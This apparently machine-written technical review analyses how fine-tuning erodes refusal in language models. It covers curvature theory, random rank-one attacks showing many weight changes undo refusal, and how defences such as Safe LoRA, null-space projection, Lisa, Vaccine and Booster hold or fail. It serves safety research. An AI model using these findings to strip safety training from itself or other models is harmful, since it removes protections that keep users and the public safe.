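A model with two weights, x and y, illustrates how harmless fine-tuning can damage refusal. Suppose only y affects refusal, the damage is 100y², and refusal fails when the damage reaches 1. Let the fine-tuning loss be −x − 0.2xy. Both weights start at zero, where changing y doesn't affect the loss, so training at first increases only x. Once x has grown, increasing y also lowers the loss. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about 0.1t², so the damage is about 100 × (0.1t²)² = t⁴.

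The table compares this path with a straight one that overlaps slightly with the sensitive direction from the start, so that y = 0.1t.

| Training time | Damage on the straight path (t²) | Damage on the curved path (t⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 5.06 |

Halfway to failure, fine-tuning along the curved path has done only 6% of the damage needed. A developer who tested the model then would see almost nothing wrong, and the later failure would look sudden even though the damage grew smoothly.

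### Three conditions and the fourth-power law

Springer and colleagues give three conditions for this to happen in a real model, which they collectively call the Alignment Instability Condition. In their notation, P is the projection onto M, and F^½, the square root of F, scales each eigenvector of F by the square root of its eigenvalue.

- Low-rank sensitivity: the d largest eigenvalues are all at least λ, and the others add up to no more than a small number ε.
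- Initial orthogonality: the gradient has almost no component in M, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
- Curvature coupling: the acceleration has a substantial component in M, so ‖F^½P(∇g)g‖ ≥ γ.

Applying F^½P to the expansion of the path gives the distance moved into M, weighted by sensitivity. Curvature coupling makes the t² term at least γt²/2, and initial orthogonality keeps the term in t small. The damage is half the square of the weighted distance, so if we ignore the smaller terms it is at least

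½ (γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8

In the two-weight model, the eigenvalue for y is 200, so γ = 0.2 × √200 ≈ 2.83. The formula again gives damage proportional to t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment under these conditions "structurally inevitable". A more cautious abstract, with Springer listed as an author, appears under the title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026), a paper by Turbal, Metevier and colleagues. It presents the conditions as sufficient for damage and states only that fixed first-order protection can fail. This wording fits the mathematics better, because a theorem about models that meet three conditions does not show how many models do.

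### Gaps in the derivation

The theory assumes that the starting model already gives the ideal distribution of answers to safety prompts. The damage is purely quadratic at first only if this holds. If some weight change would still improve refusal, the opposite change initially damages it in proportion to the distance moved, and this effect can outweigh the t⁴ term early in training.

Ordinary chat models don't seem to be at this optimum. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, as few as 256 extra safety examples cut the attack success rate from 6.2% to zero on Llama 3.1 8B and from 7.3% to zero on Qwen 2.5 7B. Springer and colleagues offer a weaker assumption in an appendix, but it still requires that no small weight change improves the skill in direct proportion to its size.

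The proof also has a gap. Its lower bound on damage contains an error term that grows with t³, which Springer and colleagues drop when they state the fourth-power law. But t³ is larger than t⁴ when t is below 1. The bound therefore guarantees damage only if t is large enough for the t⁴ term to exceed the error, yet small enough for the expansion to remain accurate. In some models, no value of t may meet both conditions. The two-weight model avoids the problem because its damage is exactly quadratic in y. Fourth-power growth is plausible in similarly simple cases, but the proof doesn't establish it in general.

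The sensitive subspace can also rotate as the weights change. In the main argument, this rotation helps explain why directions that were safe at first become dangerous. In the appendix, however, rotation subtracts ρt² from the guaranteed movement into M, so the fourth-power law holds only if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh this loss.

Springer and colleagues tested whether sensitivity is low-rank and whether finished updates that overlap with M do more harm. They did not measure the coupling γ, because calculating it for a large model takes too much compute, and they did not follow damage over time. The claim that curvature drives the damage therefore depends on the theory.

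### Eigenvalues and the overlap score

Springer and colleagues estimated F separately for each weight matrix. They computed gradients for 100 safe answers and used a random projection to compress each gradient to 4,096 numbers. For every type of weight matrix, the eigenvalues of F fell steeply after the first few.

A matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so some of this low rank was guaranteed. Springer and colleagues did not report the same measurement for an ordinary skill, but *When Safety Routing Breaks* makes that comparison, using science questions. The largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for refusals and 27% for science questions. The estimated rank was 8 for refusals and 11 for science. Sensitivity is therefore more concentrated for refusal, but low rank alone doesn't distinguish refusal from other skills.

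Springer and colleagues then defined an overlap score for the change ΔW that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix. If v is the compressed list of the entries of ΔW, the score is

OS = vᵀFv

The damage is twice what the quadratic formula predicts for the compressed update. The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, fine-tuned on seven datasets both with LoRA and by training all the weights. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful. The table gives the average ratings.

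| Training data | Qwen, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, all weights | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of dialogues | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random general instructions | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 random mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 general instructions selected for their gradients | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
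| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Fine-tuning on a hundred school mathematics problems damaged Qwen's safety almost as much as fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but had little or no effect on LLaMA's. LLaMA's harmfulness rating fell very slightly when Springer and colleagues trained it with LoRA on summaries or mathematics, although they write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. Similarly, in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, LoRA training on 5,000 harmless examples raised Qwen 2.5 7B's attack success rate only from 7.3% to 9.1%.

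When Springer and colleagues trained all the weights, the overlap score was higher for the two bad-advice datasets and the openly harmful one than for the summaries, random instructions and mathematics. The overlap score did not clearly separate the selected instructions from the harmless datasets, although training on the selected instructions raised the harmful score to about 3.7 on both models. An earlier study had chosen these instructions with a gradient-matching method designed to find harmless examples that break safety. They are the only "seemingly benign" dataset that doesn't teach bad advice, so the overlap score failed on the case closest to the original puzzle. Springer and colleagues suggest that the random compression may have added noise, or that the general instructions were too varied.

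With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. One explanation they offer is that LoRA adds strong new directions to the weights, making the original Fisher matrix a poor guide. Another is that curvature matters more under LoRA, so a score that ignores it is inadequate. Testing the second explanation would require the coupling they couldn't compute.

Even where the score works, it doesn't show that the path was curved, because a straight path into M can end at the same weights and have the same score. The score also grows with the square of the update's length, so a dataset may score highly because it moves the weights further, whatever the direction. Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk in advance, but computing it requires the finished weight change, so a developer could use it before testing the model's safety but not before training the model.

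### Does training start at right angles?

Some evidence suggests that a simpler, first-order explanation is enough. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, trained Llama 2 on general instructions and compared the direction that most improved task performance with the direction that made harmful answers more likely and refusals less likely. The cosine similarity between the two was above 0.3 in many layers and at many stages of training, and the loss on harmful answers fell along with the loss on the task.

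That is far above the near-zero overlap of random directions. If training in the two-weight model began with an overlap of 0.3, the overlap alone would cause damage of 9t², and refusal would fail at t = 1/3. By then, the curved path alone would have caused only about 1% of the damage needed. Wu and colleagues did not compare the task gradient with the Fisher subspace, so their result isn't a direct test of initial orthogonality. But it shows that harmless training can move the weights towards harmful behaviour even without curvature.

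First-order overlap may not be the whole explanation either. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, training on the 100 harmless examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful ones still gave attack success rates of 53% to 55% on three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. A second selection method reduced the damage on two versions but increased it on the third. Curvature could explain the damage that remains after selection, but so could the overlap that even the least similar examples still have.

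The damage may also depend on how similar a customer's data is to the data used for the original safety training. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues study this relation in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. Springer and colleagues consider similarity alone a poor predictor of damage, since two datasets that look alike can affect the model differently.

If curvature were the main cause, movement into the sensitive directions should start slowly and speed up. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that it started fast and then slowed. They trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 5,000 harmless instructions and tracked its movement throughout training along "danger directions", which they obtained by training copies of the model on harmful answers. The model's safety score, where higher is safer, fell only from 5.0 to 4.0 during the fast movement,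 then dropped below 1.0 as the movement slowed.

The late collapse is consistent with Springer and colleagues' view that damage can stay hidden for much of a training run, but the slowing movement doesn't fit a path that accelerates into danger. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the starting model sits in a "safety basin", a region of weight space where it stays safe under moderate changes. But Wang and colleagues' danger directions may not lie in the Fisher subspace, and they may include changes common to any training on questions and answers, which could explain some of the rapid early movement.

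### How much the sensitive geometry changes

*When Safety Routing Breaks* tracked the largest Fisher eigenvalues before and after training. Extra safety training lowered them about a hundredfold in most layers, so refusal became much less sensitive to small weight changes. After training on 100 harmless examples, sensitivity continued to fall in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the MLP output matrix of the last layer. The rise for science questions was only 1.2-fold. A Fisher matrix measured before training would therefore not have shown where the model was becoming more sensitive.

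The change in sensitivity may be partly a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. The measurements use the gradient of a fixed refusal. If a single score determines the probability p that the model refuses, the gradient of log p with respect to that score is 1 − p. If p fell from 99% to 90%, the square of this gradient would rise from 0.0001 to 0.01, so measured sensitivity would rise a hundredfold simply because the model had become less likely to refuse. This doesn't explain why sensitivity rose in the last layers and fell in the middle ones, so some of the change is probably specific to those layers.

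Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, report that harmless fine-tuning hardly changes the geometry of the loss on harmful content. They compared the loss on each harmful text before and after fine-tuning. The correlation between the two was 0.85 to 0.995 for three models, but it varied widely for other kinds of data. They also mapped the loss over a two-dimensional slice of weight space for a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights. The pattern of curvature changed by 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general instructions.

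These results are compatible with the 11.2-fold rise, because Bach and colleagues measured the change in curvature by correlation, which ignores overall scale. If fine-tuning had made every point in the slice eleven times as curved, their measure would have shown no difference. A two-dimensional slice also provides little evidence about rotation in the billions of other dimensions.

Benign fine-tuning also seems to leave the recognition of harm largely intact. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains simple classifiers on a safety-trained model's activations and applies them unchanged after fine-tuning. The classifiers still identify harmful requests from the activations at the end of the request. At the last token of the whole prompt, however, harmful and harmless requests become harder to tell apart, especially in the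 models whose refusals weakened most. The sensitive directions may therefore matter mainly for turning recognition of harm into a refusal. *When Safety Routing Breaks* interprets the changes in the last layers the same way.

### A projection that is never updated

Springer and colleagues conclude that removing a fixed subspace from the updates gives only temporary protection, because curvature bends the path back. This is true if a developer checks only that the first update avoids M, but it does not follow if the developer removes the same subspace from every update. In the two-weight model, removing the change in y at each step would keep y at zero however strong the curvature was, so the fourth-power law for the original subspace would no longer apply.

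A fixed guard can still fail if the sensitive directions change during training. Suppose the damage is 100(y − 0.1x²)² instead of 100y². At the start, y is again the only sensitive direction, and the guard holds it at zero. But the models that refuse lie along the curve y = 0.1x², and the model leaves that curve as training increases x. With y held at zero, the damage is x⁴, and refusal fails when x reaches 1. A guard that recalculated the sensitive direction after every small step would let y rise along the curve, and the damage would stay close to zero.

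It is uncertain whether real models behave like this. Springer and colleagues prove an upper limit on how fast the sensitive subspace can rotate, but they don't prove that it rotates. The rise in sensitivity in the last layers shows that the geometry can change within 100 examples, but this is a change in strength and doesn't show whether the directions rotated.

Some fixed projections should also go out of date more slowly than others. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* computes its input-side projection once, from a sample of harmful prompts. If the projected updates left every trainable matrix's outputs for those prompts exactly unchanged, each layer would pass on the same activations as before, and the projection would stay valid for those prompts. In practice, the protection is approximate and covers only prompts similar to the sample, so small changes can still add up.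 The method therefore also constrains the activations.

The alternative is to recompute the protected directions during training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) does this at regular intervals to protect general ability while a model learns to be safe. Each recomputation requires extra gradient calculations on reference examples. A developer could use the same method to protect refusal, but 100 harmless examples can be enough to destroy it, so the first recomputation would have to come very early.

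## Whether harmful directions are everywhere in weight space

Recalculating the protected directions during training helps only if there are few enough harmful directions to protect. Lu and colleagues argue that there are far too many. They call these directions "ubiquitous" in weight space and conclude that an attacker can always find an unprotected one.

The argument that harmful directions are everywhere in weight space starts from an experiment in which training undid refusal even though it could change only a small, random part of that space. Two such parts are almost always nearly orthogonal, and each almost certainly contains a direction that makes harmful answers more likely. On this argument, a defence that blocks a limited set of directions must miss other harmful ones.

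### The random rank-one experiment

Lu and colleagues tested whether harmful directions are everywhere in weight space by using a rank-one version of LoRA with fixed random input vectors. For each weight matrix W, they drew an input vector a at random and trained only the output vector b, which started at zero, so the model used W + baᵀ. Ordinary LoRA would not have tested this idea, because it also trains a and can turn the update towards whatever direction works best.

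They ran this attack eight times on Llama 3.1 8B, with new random vectors each time, and the harmful score rose above 65% in every run. Unrestricted LoRA at rank 16 gave scores of 67.8% to 74.2% in their main experiments. The restriction therefore seems to have weakened the attack only slightly, though the two sets of runs may have used different training data. The cosine similarity between the updates from any two runs was below 0.01 in absolute value.

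Eight trials are enough for this purpose, because if fewer than 69% of random choices worked, eight successes in a row would have a probability below 5%. The more serious problem is that the term "rank one" doesn't show how many numbers were trained. The vector b has one trainable number for every output of its matrix. If Lu and colleagues adapted every linear layer, as in their other experiments, each run had about 1.4 million trainable numbers. That is only 0.02% of the model's weights, but it leaves the optimiser a great deal of choice.

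### What the two propositions prove

The first proposition is that rank-one updates with random input vectors become closer to orthogonal as the matrix gets wider. By the cosine identity, two rank-one updates are nearly orthogonal whenever their input vectors are, regardless of their output vectors, and random input vectors are closer to orthogonal in wider matrices.

The second proposition is that training b can lower the loss on harmful answers. Let G be the gradient of that loss with respect to W. The gradient with respect to b is then Ga, which is zero only if a is orthogonal to every row of G. If G is not zero, the vectors that meet this condition lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, and a random a has zero probability of landing in it. Some small change to b will therefore lower the loss.

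The same proof works for almost any training goal, including answering in French or refusing every request. It also doesn't show that training will get far. Suppose b is a single number and the loss is 5 − 0.002b + b². The slope at b = 0 is −0.002, so training can begin, but the loss can't fall below 4.999999. Lu and colleagues concede that their proposition is only local and rely on the experiment to show that training succeeds.

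They also conclude that the harmful gradient does not align with any single low-dimensional subspace. The proof can't support this, because it requires only that G is not zero and works just as well if G has rank one. Suppose G = δvᵀ, where v is the input and δ is the direction in the output that raises the loss. Then Ga = (aᵀv)δ, so b starts to move along δ or directly against it, whatever a is. A first training step of size η changes the output for v by

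−η(aᵀv)²δ

The square is never negative, so this change points the same way in every run. Eight random choices of a would give eight nearly orthogonal weight changes that initially shift the activations in exactly the same direction.

Real gradients have a higher rank, but they can be quite concentrated, as Zhang and colleagues found for refusals. If gradients from harmful answers are similar, training would have pushed the eight runs strongly toward similar output vectors.

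Lu and colleagues extend the second proposition to models with a defence. They argue that if the defence blocks far fewer input directions than the matrix has, a random a will almost surely still leave a usable gradient. This assumes that part of the gradient lies outside the blocked directions. If G = δvᵀ and the defence blocks v, for example, no choice of a leaves any gradient. The assumption is reasonable for defences on the input side, because real gradients are unlikely to lie entirely within a small set of blocked directions. The argument doesn't cover defences on the output side, such as multiplying every update by (I − rrᵀ), because no choice of a would let b change the output along r.

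### Why the updates were bound to look orthogonal

Even if all eight runs had learned exactly the same b, two updates to the same matrix with 4,096 inputs would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.016, positive or negative. Across the whole model, the values from different matrices would mostly cancel, leaving about 0.001 if every matrix contributed equally.

Lu and colleagues report one cosine for each pair of runs but do not say whether it covers a single matrix or the whole model. If it covers the whole model, eight identical output vectors would produce values below 0.01. If it covers one matrix with 4,096 inputs, the vectors probably differed, because identical ones would have produced values above 0.01 in about half of the 28 pairs.

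The same b can work with unrelated input vectors, as in the two-by-two example, if each of them overlaps with what harmful requests have in common. If real activations share a large common part, a random input vector will overlap with it somewhat, and the update will act much like adding a fixed vector to the activations on every text. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* found trained LoRA updates that behave almost like this. An attacker's update could then subtract the refusal direction on every text, without needing to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, because the model already answers the harmless ones.

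### How one direction can appear in every random subspace

Each trial of the random search covered a whole subspace, so the search could succeed even if harmful directions were sparse. A random subspace almost always allows some movement along any given direction, just as someone who can walk only along one random straight line across a plain can get further east unless the line runs exactly north to south. Lu and colleagues reason that a random search would almost certainly fail if harmful directions were sparse, which would be true if each trial tested a single random direction.

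Suppose that refusal depends on just one direction in the weight space of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. An update with a random a can still move the weights along that direction if training finds a suitable b. Typically, only 1/64 of the update's length lies along the direction, so the attack works but needs an update about 64 times as long as one pointing straight along it.

The cosines between runs would not show that the runs shared this direction. Each update has a cosine of 1/64 with it, which contributes only 1/4,096, or about 0.0002, to the cosine between two updates. Even if each update had a cosine of 0.09 with the shared direction, the contribution would be 0.008, below the reported limit of 0.01.

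The lengths of the updates would be more informative. If the random runs had to move the weights much further than unrestricted training did, that would suggest that refusal is most sensitive to a few directions that the random subspaces only partly contain. Lu and colleagues do not report the lengths for these runs.

Harmful directions are "ubiquitous" only in the sense that a large random subspace usually contains some direction that training can use to undo refusal. The experiment also doesn't show that most directions are harmful. In each run, training found one direction in a space of about 1.4 million dimensions, and Springer and colleagues estimate that a step in a direction chosen at random should do almost no damage. *AsFT* also distinguishes harmful updates from random ones, because the two lie at different angles to the change that safety training made.

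### Ordinary tasks work with random inputs too

Freezing LoRA's input matrix, A, at random values works for many kinds of fine-tuning, not only harmful training. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) found that A extracts features from the input and the output matrix, B, turns them into the desired output. Its theory suggests that freezing A as a random orthogonal matrix can help a model generalise to new examples, and its experiments on several models and datasets support this. *LoRA-DA* (2025) reports that freezing A has little effect on final accuracy, and describes a version of LoRA that freezes A to save memory.

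We should therefore expect a random input vector to work for many behaviours that fine-tuning can teach. To show that harmful behaviour is unusually easy to reach, Lu and colleagues would have had to train the same random subspaces on ordinary tasks and compare the number of steps and the distance moved. This is little comfort to a defender, though, because a model can still learn to give harmful answers this way.

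### How few trainable dimensions are enough

Researchers can measure how widespread the routes are by shrinking the part of the model that the attacker can train until the attack fails. Lee and colleagues did this by layer in a further version of their freezing experiment, where training on 100 harmful examples could change only a few layers at one end of each model.

Training only the first four layers reduced refusal to between 0% and 32% on all six models, and a moderation model flagged 50% to 95% of the answers as unsafe. Training only the last four layers removed most refusals on five of the six. These two attacks change entirely different weights, so the cosine between their updates is exactly zero. This is evidence that separate weight changes can undo refusal, and it is clearer than the evidence from the random trials.

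Training only the last layer cut refusal to 13% or less on four of the six models. OLMo-2-7B still refused 66% to 73% of requests, and OLMo-2-13B refused 90% to 96% and gave no unsafe answers. A LoRA update to one layer of a model this size has hundreds of thousands of trainable numbers, so a large number of dimensions does not guarantee success, and their location in the network also matters. Longer training or more examples might have cut refusal on these two models as well.

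Models that stopped refusing harmful requests did not always give harmful answers. After the last-layer attack, Qwen2.5-14B refused only 7% to 10% of harmful requests, but at most 3% of its answers were unsafe. Lu and colleagues counted harmful answers rather than missing refusals, so their random trials met a stricter standard.

Lee and colleagues also tested how much of a finished update the attack needed. They trained rank-16 updates to the attention matrices of four models and used singular value decomposition to split each matrix's update into pieces. Deleting the two largest pieces restored refusal to 76–100%, while deleting two random directions never restored it above 26%. The attacks' effect was therefore concentrated in the largest pieces, although the comparison is not entirely fair because they also account for most of the update's size.

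The attack did not need the update to be concentrated in a few pieces. With a training penalty on concentration, the update to Llama 3.1 8B spread almost evenly over all 16 pieces, and refusal still fell to 0–2%. Deleting the two largest pieces now restored no refusals. Because the pieces of one matrix's update write along orthogonal output directions, the even spread means that the attack did not depend on one or two strong output directions in each matrix. The spread-out updates were also less than 40% as long as the ordinary ones.

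This is better evidence for multiple routes than the random rank-one trials, which did not compare output directions. But it doesn't show that there are 16 separate mechanisms, because orthogonal output directions can all contribute to a single signal, as in the simple model of a refusal cone.

The number of dimensions needed for training is different from the number of activation directions that someone must remove to stop a model from refusing. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), removing one direction was enough in the smaller Qwen3 models, but the 8-billion-weight model needed at least three removed before the attack success rate passed 50%.

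### One mechanism or many

The claim that many distinct weight changes can undo refusal is well supported. The random trials do not show whether those changes work through one mechanism or many, but the following comparisons would help determine this.

| Comparison | Expected result with one mechanism | Expected result with several |
|---|---|---|
| The output vectors b that different runs learned for the same matrix | Cosines near 1 or −1 | Cosines near 0 |
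| The changes in activations on the same harmful requests | Shifts along much the same direction | Shifts in different directions |
| A run that cannot write along the refusal direction | Most refusals survive | Refusal still fails |

A cosine of −1 counts as agreement because the random vector a may have a negative dot product with the activations, and b must then point the opposite way to have the same effect. Cosines near zero would be harder to interpret, because later layers could turn different outputs into the same signal.

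The first comparison would also need harmless fine-tuning runs as a control. In tests by Ponkshe and colleagues, harmful updates overlapped with mathematical ones more than chance would predict, so similar output vectors in harmful runs could reflect changes common to all fine-tuning. The similarity would point to a shared way of undoing refusal only if harmful runs were more similar to each other than to harmless runs.

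#### Changes in the activations

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* makes a version of the second comparison for training on harmless data. It covers 138 versions of eight models, fine-tuned on five datasets from different random starting points. It measures how far apart harmful and harmless requests remain along the original model's refusal direction, relative to their spread.

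A median of 43% of the original separation remained in models whose compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points, compared with 88% in the others. Many different weight changes that weakened refusal therefore had a similar effect on the activations.

Part of the effect comes with fine-tuning in general. A classifier for request length, which is unrelated to harm, also lost separation just before the answer. It kept 58% of its separation in the models that lost refusals and 72% in the others. The paper makes no causal claim, and the shrinking refusal signal could be a symptom of the change in behaviour rather than its cause. Deliberate harmful training might also work differently.

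Lee and colleagues provide causal evidence about harmful training, though from only four runs. When they replaced all of the harmfully trained model's activations at one layer with the original model's, refusal returned to between 85% and 100%. They then restored only the direction along which the two models' activations differed most. This brought refusal to 82% at one layer and 100% at another on OLMo-2-13B, but to only 17% on Yi-1.5-9B and between 0% and 35% on Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the random trials.

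Putting back the original refusal direction did not work much better on Llama. The best attempt reached 37%, compared with 92% before the attack. On a Qwen model it reached 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of harmless prompts. Losing a single signal may therefore explain most of the damage in one model but not in another.

The direction with the largest difference may not be the one that matters for refusal, because fine-tuning also changes features such as style. In one Llama run, restoring everything at a late layer except that direction brought refusal back to 68%, while restoring that direction alone gave 3%. The failure of the single-direction repair on Llama therefore doesn't prove that refusal needs several directions there.

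#### Training with the refusal direction held back

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) came close to the third comparison in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*. During training, they penalised changes in the activations' component along the refusal direction. In one test, they trained Llama 2 7B on reasoning problems and dialogue, with 100 harmful examples mixed in. They then averaged the harmfulness ratings of its responses, on a scale from 1 to 5, over six sets of harmful requests, four of which used jailbreaks.

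The original model's average was 1.20. Training without the penalty raised it to 3.76, and training with a mild penalty throughout raised it almost as much, to 3.63. A strong penalty early in training, followed by ordinary training, raised it to 2.29. On one set of plain harmful requests, the mild penalty gave a slightly worse rating than no penalty, 3.58 compared with 3.42.

The partial success of the strong penalty suggests that changes along the refusal direction are one cause of the damage. The remaining harm could have come through other directions, but this test can't establish that. A penalty discourages movement along a direction without preventing it, and Du and colleagues applied theirs to training texts that were mostly harmless. In the stronger version, they also removed the penalty partway through the run, after which the model could change along the refusal direction again.

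A decisive experiment would stop every trained matrix from writing along the refusal direction. It would also have to hold the activations' component along that direction at its original level on harmful requests, because changes to earlier layers can make the frozen weights write less along it. If training from random input vectors still produced harmful answers, at least one way of making the model answer harmfully would not depend on weakening the original refusal signal.

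A related experiment suggests that a block of this kind might hold at first and fail later. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving incorrect financial advice, makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. They found a few internal features that controlled this wider misbehaviour in Llama 3.1 8B and added a penalty for strengthening them during training. The penalty cut the wider misbehaviour by up to 95% while the model still learned the narrow task. The misbehaviour returned with prolonged training, and they found evidence consistent with rerouting through other features or layers. If refusal behaves the same way, most short attacks may share one easy route, and other routes may matter only when an attacker trains for longer.

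## Defences that restrict how fine-tuning may change the weights

If most short fine-tuning attacks remove safety training through the same easy change to the weights, a defence could do some good by blocking only that change. A company that offers fine-tuning can try this by restricting every weight update, or by choosing which of the customer's examples to train on. A developer that releases the weights can only prepare the model before release.

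### Projecting the update

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, correct a LoRA update after the customer's training has finished. For each weight matrix, they subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's and call the difference V. They assume that V captures what safety training changed. If the customer's update ΔW strays too far from the output directions of V, they replace it with its projection onto them:

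ΔW′ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀΔW

Correcting about 11% of the layers was enough on Llama 2 7B, while Llama 3 8B needed up to 35%.

If V is a square matrix of full rank, the exact formula, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, gives the identity matrix, so the projection changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues also offer a faster version, VVᵀ/‖V‖, which often worked better. After training on 100 harmful examples, the average harmfulness rating on the scale from 1 to 5 was 1.055 with the faster version and 1.18 with the exact formula.

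The faster version multiplies the update along each output direction of V by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is the size of V's piece in that direction, so it isn't a projection. If V has two pieces, of sizes 0.3 and 0.4, then ‖V‖ is 0.5 and the factors are 0.18 and 0.32, so the update shrinks by more than two thirds in both directions. Some of the protection may therefore come from undoing most of what the corrected layers learned, whatever its direction.

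Other teams' tests of Safe LoRA disagree. On Llama 2 7B, *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* reports that Safe LoRA cut the average share of harmful answers over three tasks from 40.5% to 17.6%. On Llama 3.1 8B, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, measured an attack success rate of 99% with Safe LoRA and 98% with no defence. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and mathematical updates have equal shares of their energy in this kind of subspace. This gives a reason to expect failures, since a projection onto the subspace would keep the same share of each.

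Null-space methods work the opposite way. They project updates away from directions that matter for safety, and they usually do so on the input side. The method in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* runs the safe model on a few hundred harmful prompts and collects the inputs to each weight matrix as the columns of X. It then builds a projection P onto the directions that none of those inputs use, so that PX = 0. Training changes the matrix only through BAP, where B and A are the usual LoRA matrices. For the sampled prompts, the output is

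(W + BAP)X = WX

whatever B and A become. The assumption is that new harmful prompts produce inputs much like the sampled ones.

With real data the equation holds only approximately. In a model with 4,096 inputs per matrix, 520 prompts of eight tokens each produce more than 4,096 input vectors, which could span the whole space and leave no unused directions. A practical projection then has to treat rarely used directions as unused. The sample also contains only prompts, so the equation doesn't cover inputs that arise once the model starts answering.

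The projection nevertheless greatly reduced harmful answers. When the team trained Llama 2 7B on school mathematics with 10% harmful examples mixed in, the model gave harmful answers to 3.6% of harmful requests, compared with 52% when they left out only the projection. Its accuracy on the mathematics was 28.0%, higher than the 23.8% from ordinary LoRA. With a sample of only 120 prompts, 24.8% of the answers were harmful, but with more than 220, between 4% and 6% were. The developers ran these tests themselves and did not include an attacker who knew about the projection and chose examples to get around it.

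### Staying close to the safe model

Lisa, a defence from 2024, adds to the training loss a penalty that grows as the weights move away from those of the safe model in any direction. The assumption is that a model close to a safe one is also safe.

Lu and colleagues tested this assumption by training Llama 3.1 8B on 500 harmful examples, with a penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values. After 60 steps, the weights were at a distance of 0.90 from those values, and 8% of the model's answers to harmful requests were harmful. After 600 steps, the distance was 0.88, but 73% of the answers were harmful. Ordinary training on film reviews, without the penalty, moved the weights by more than 2.

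Two models that are each 0.9 from the safe model can be up to 1.8 from each other, so training could still move the weights a long way without exceeding the limit. Lu and colleagues conclude that the limit failed because weight space is redundant. Sensitivity to a few directions would explain the result equally well. In the earlier example with two weight directions, refusal failed after a move of 0.1 along one or 10 along the other. A limit of 0.9 would block the longer move but still allow the shorter one, which is enough to make refusal fail.

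The test used a soft penalty instead of a hard cap, and at a distance of 0.9 the penalty added less than 0.01 to the loss. A hard cap at 0.9 would have allowed both models, so the assumption would still fail at that distance. A much tighter cap might have kept the model safe, but Lu and colleagues did not look for one or measure how much a customer could still teach the model under it.

### Preparing the activations and gradients

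Vaccine, also from 2024, acts before the customer's training begins. Its premise is that harmful fine-tuning destroys refusal by shifting the activations, so it trains the model to keep refusing when they shift. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, set out the procedure. If h is the output of an attention part and g is the gradient of the refusal loss with respect to h, Vaccine replaces h with

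h + ρg/‖g‖

and trains the model to refuse anyway. The added vector has length ρ and points in the direction that raises the refusal loss fastest, so it approximates the worst shift of that size. The method offers no protection against larger shifts, or against ones that build up in a different way over many steps.

In a second test, Lu and colleagues penalised drift, measured as the average distance between the activations of the trained model and those of the safe one. Drift stayed at about 35 between steps 120 and 480, below the level that harmless training reached, but the harmful score rose from 12% to 59%. Average distance can easily miss a harmful change because it doesn't measure direction. For example, if the activations' shift goes from (35, 0) to (34.6, 5), its length hardly changes, but the activations have moved 5 units along the second direction, which could be the refusal direction.

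This result counts against drift as a measure of safety more than it counts against Vaccine, which doesn't limit drift during the customer's training.

Booster (2025) prepares the model's response to harmful gradients instead. During safety training, it computes the gradient g_h of the loss on harmful answers, takes one trial step of length ε against it, and computes the gradient again at the new weights, g̃_h. It then returns to the original weights and updates them with

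g_s + λ(g_h − g̃_h)

where g_s is the ordinary gradient for refusals. The extra term penalises the amount by which the trial step lowered the harmful loss. If the step lowers it from 4.0 to 3.5, for example, Booster pushes the weights towards a place where the same step would gain less than 0.5.

Booster works only if an attack that starts slowly stays slow. Its single trial step measures the harmful loss only near the current weights, and the loss may fall steeply further on. Weakening the gradient may not slow even the start of the attack by much, because many training programs use the optimiser AdamW, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. An attacker whose gradients are all five times smaller therefore takes steps of about the same length. Booster should help more when harmful examples are a small part of the data, because their weakened gradients then make up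 a smaller share of each update relative to those of the harmless examples.

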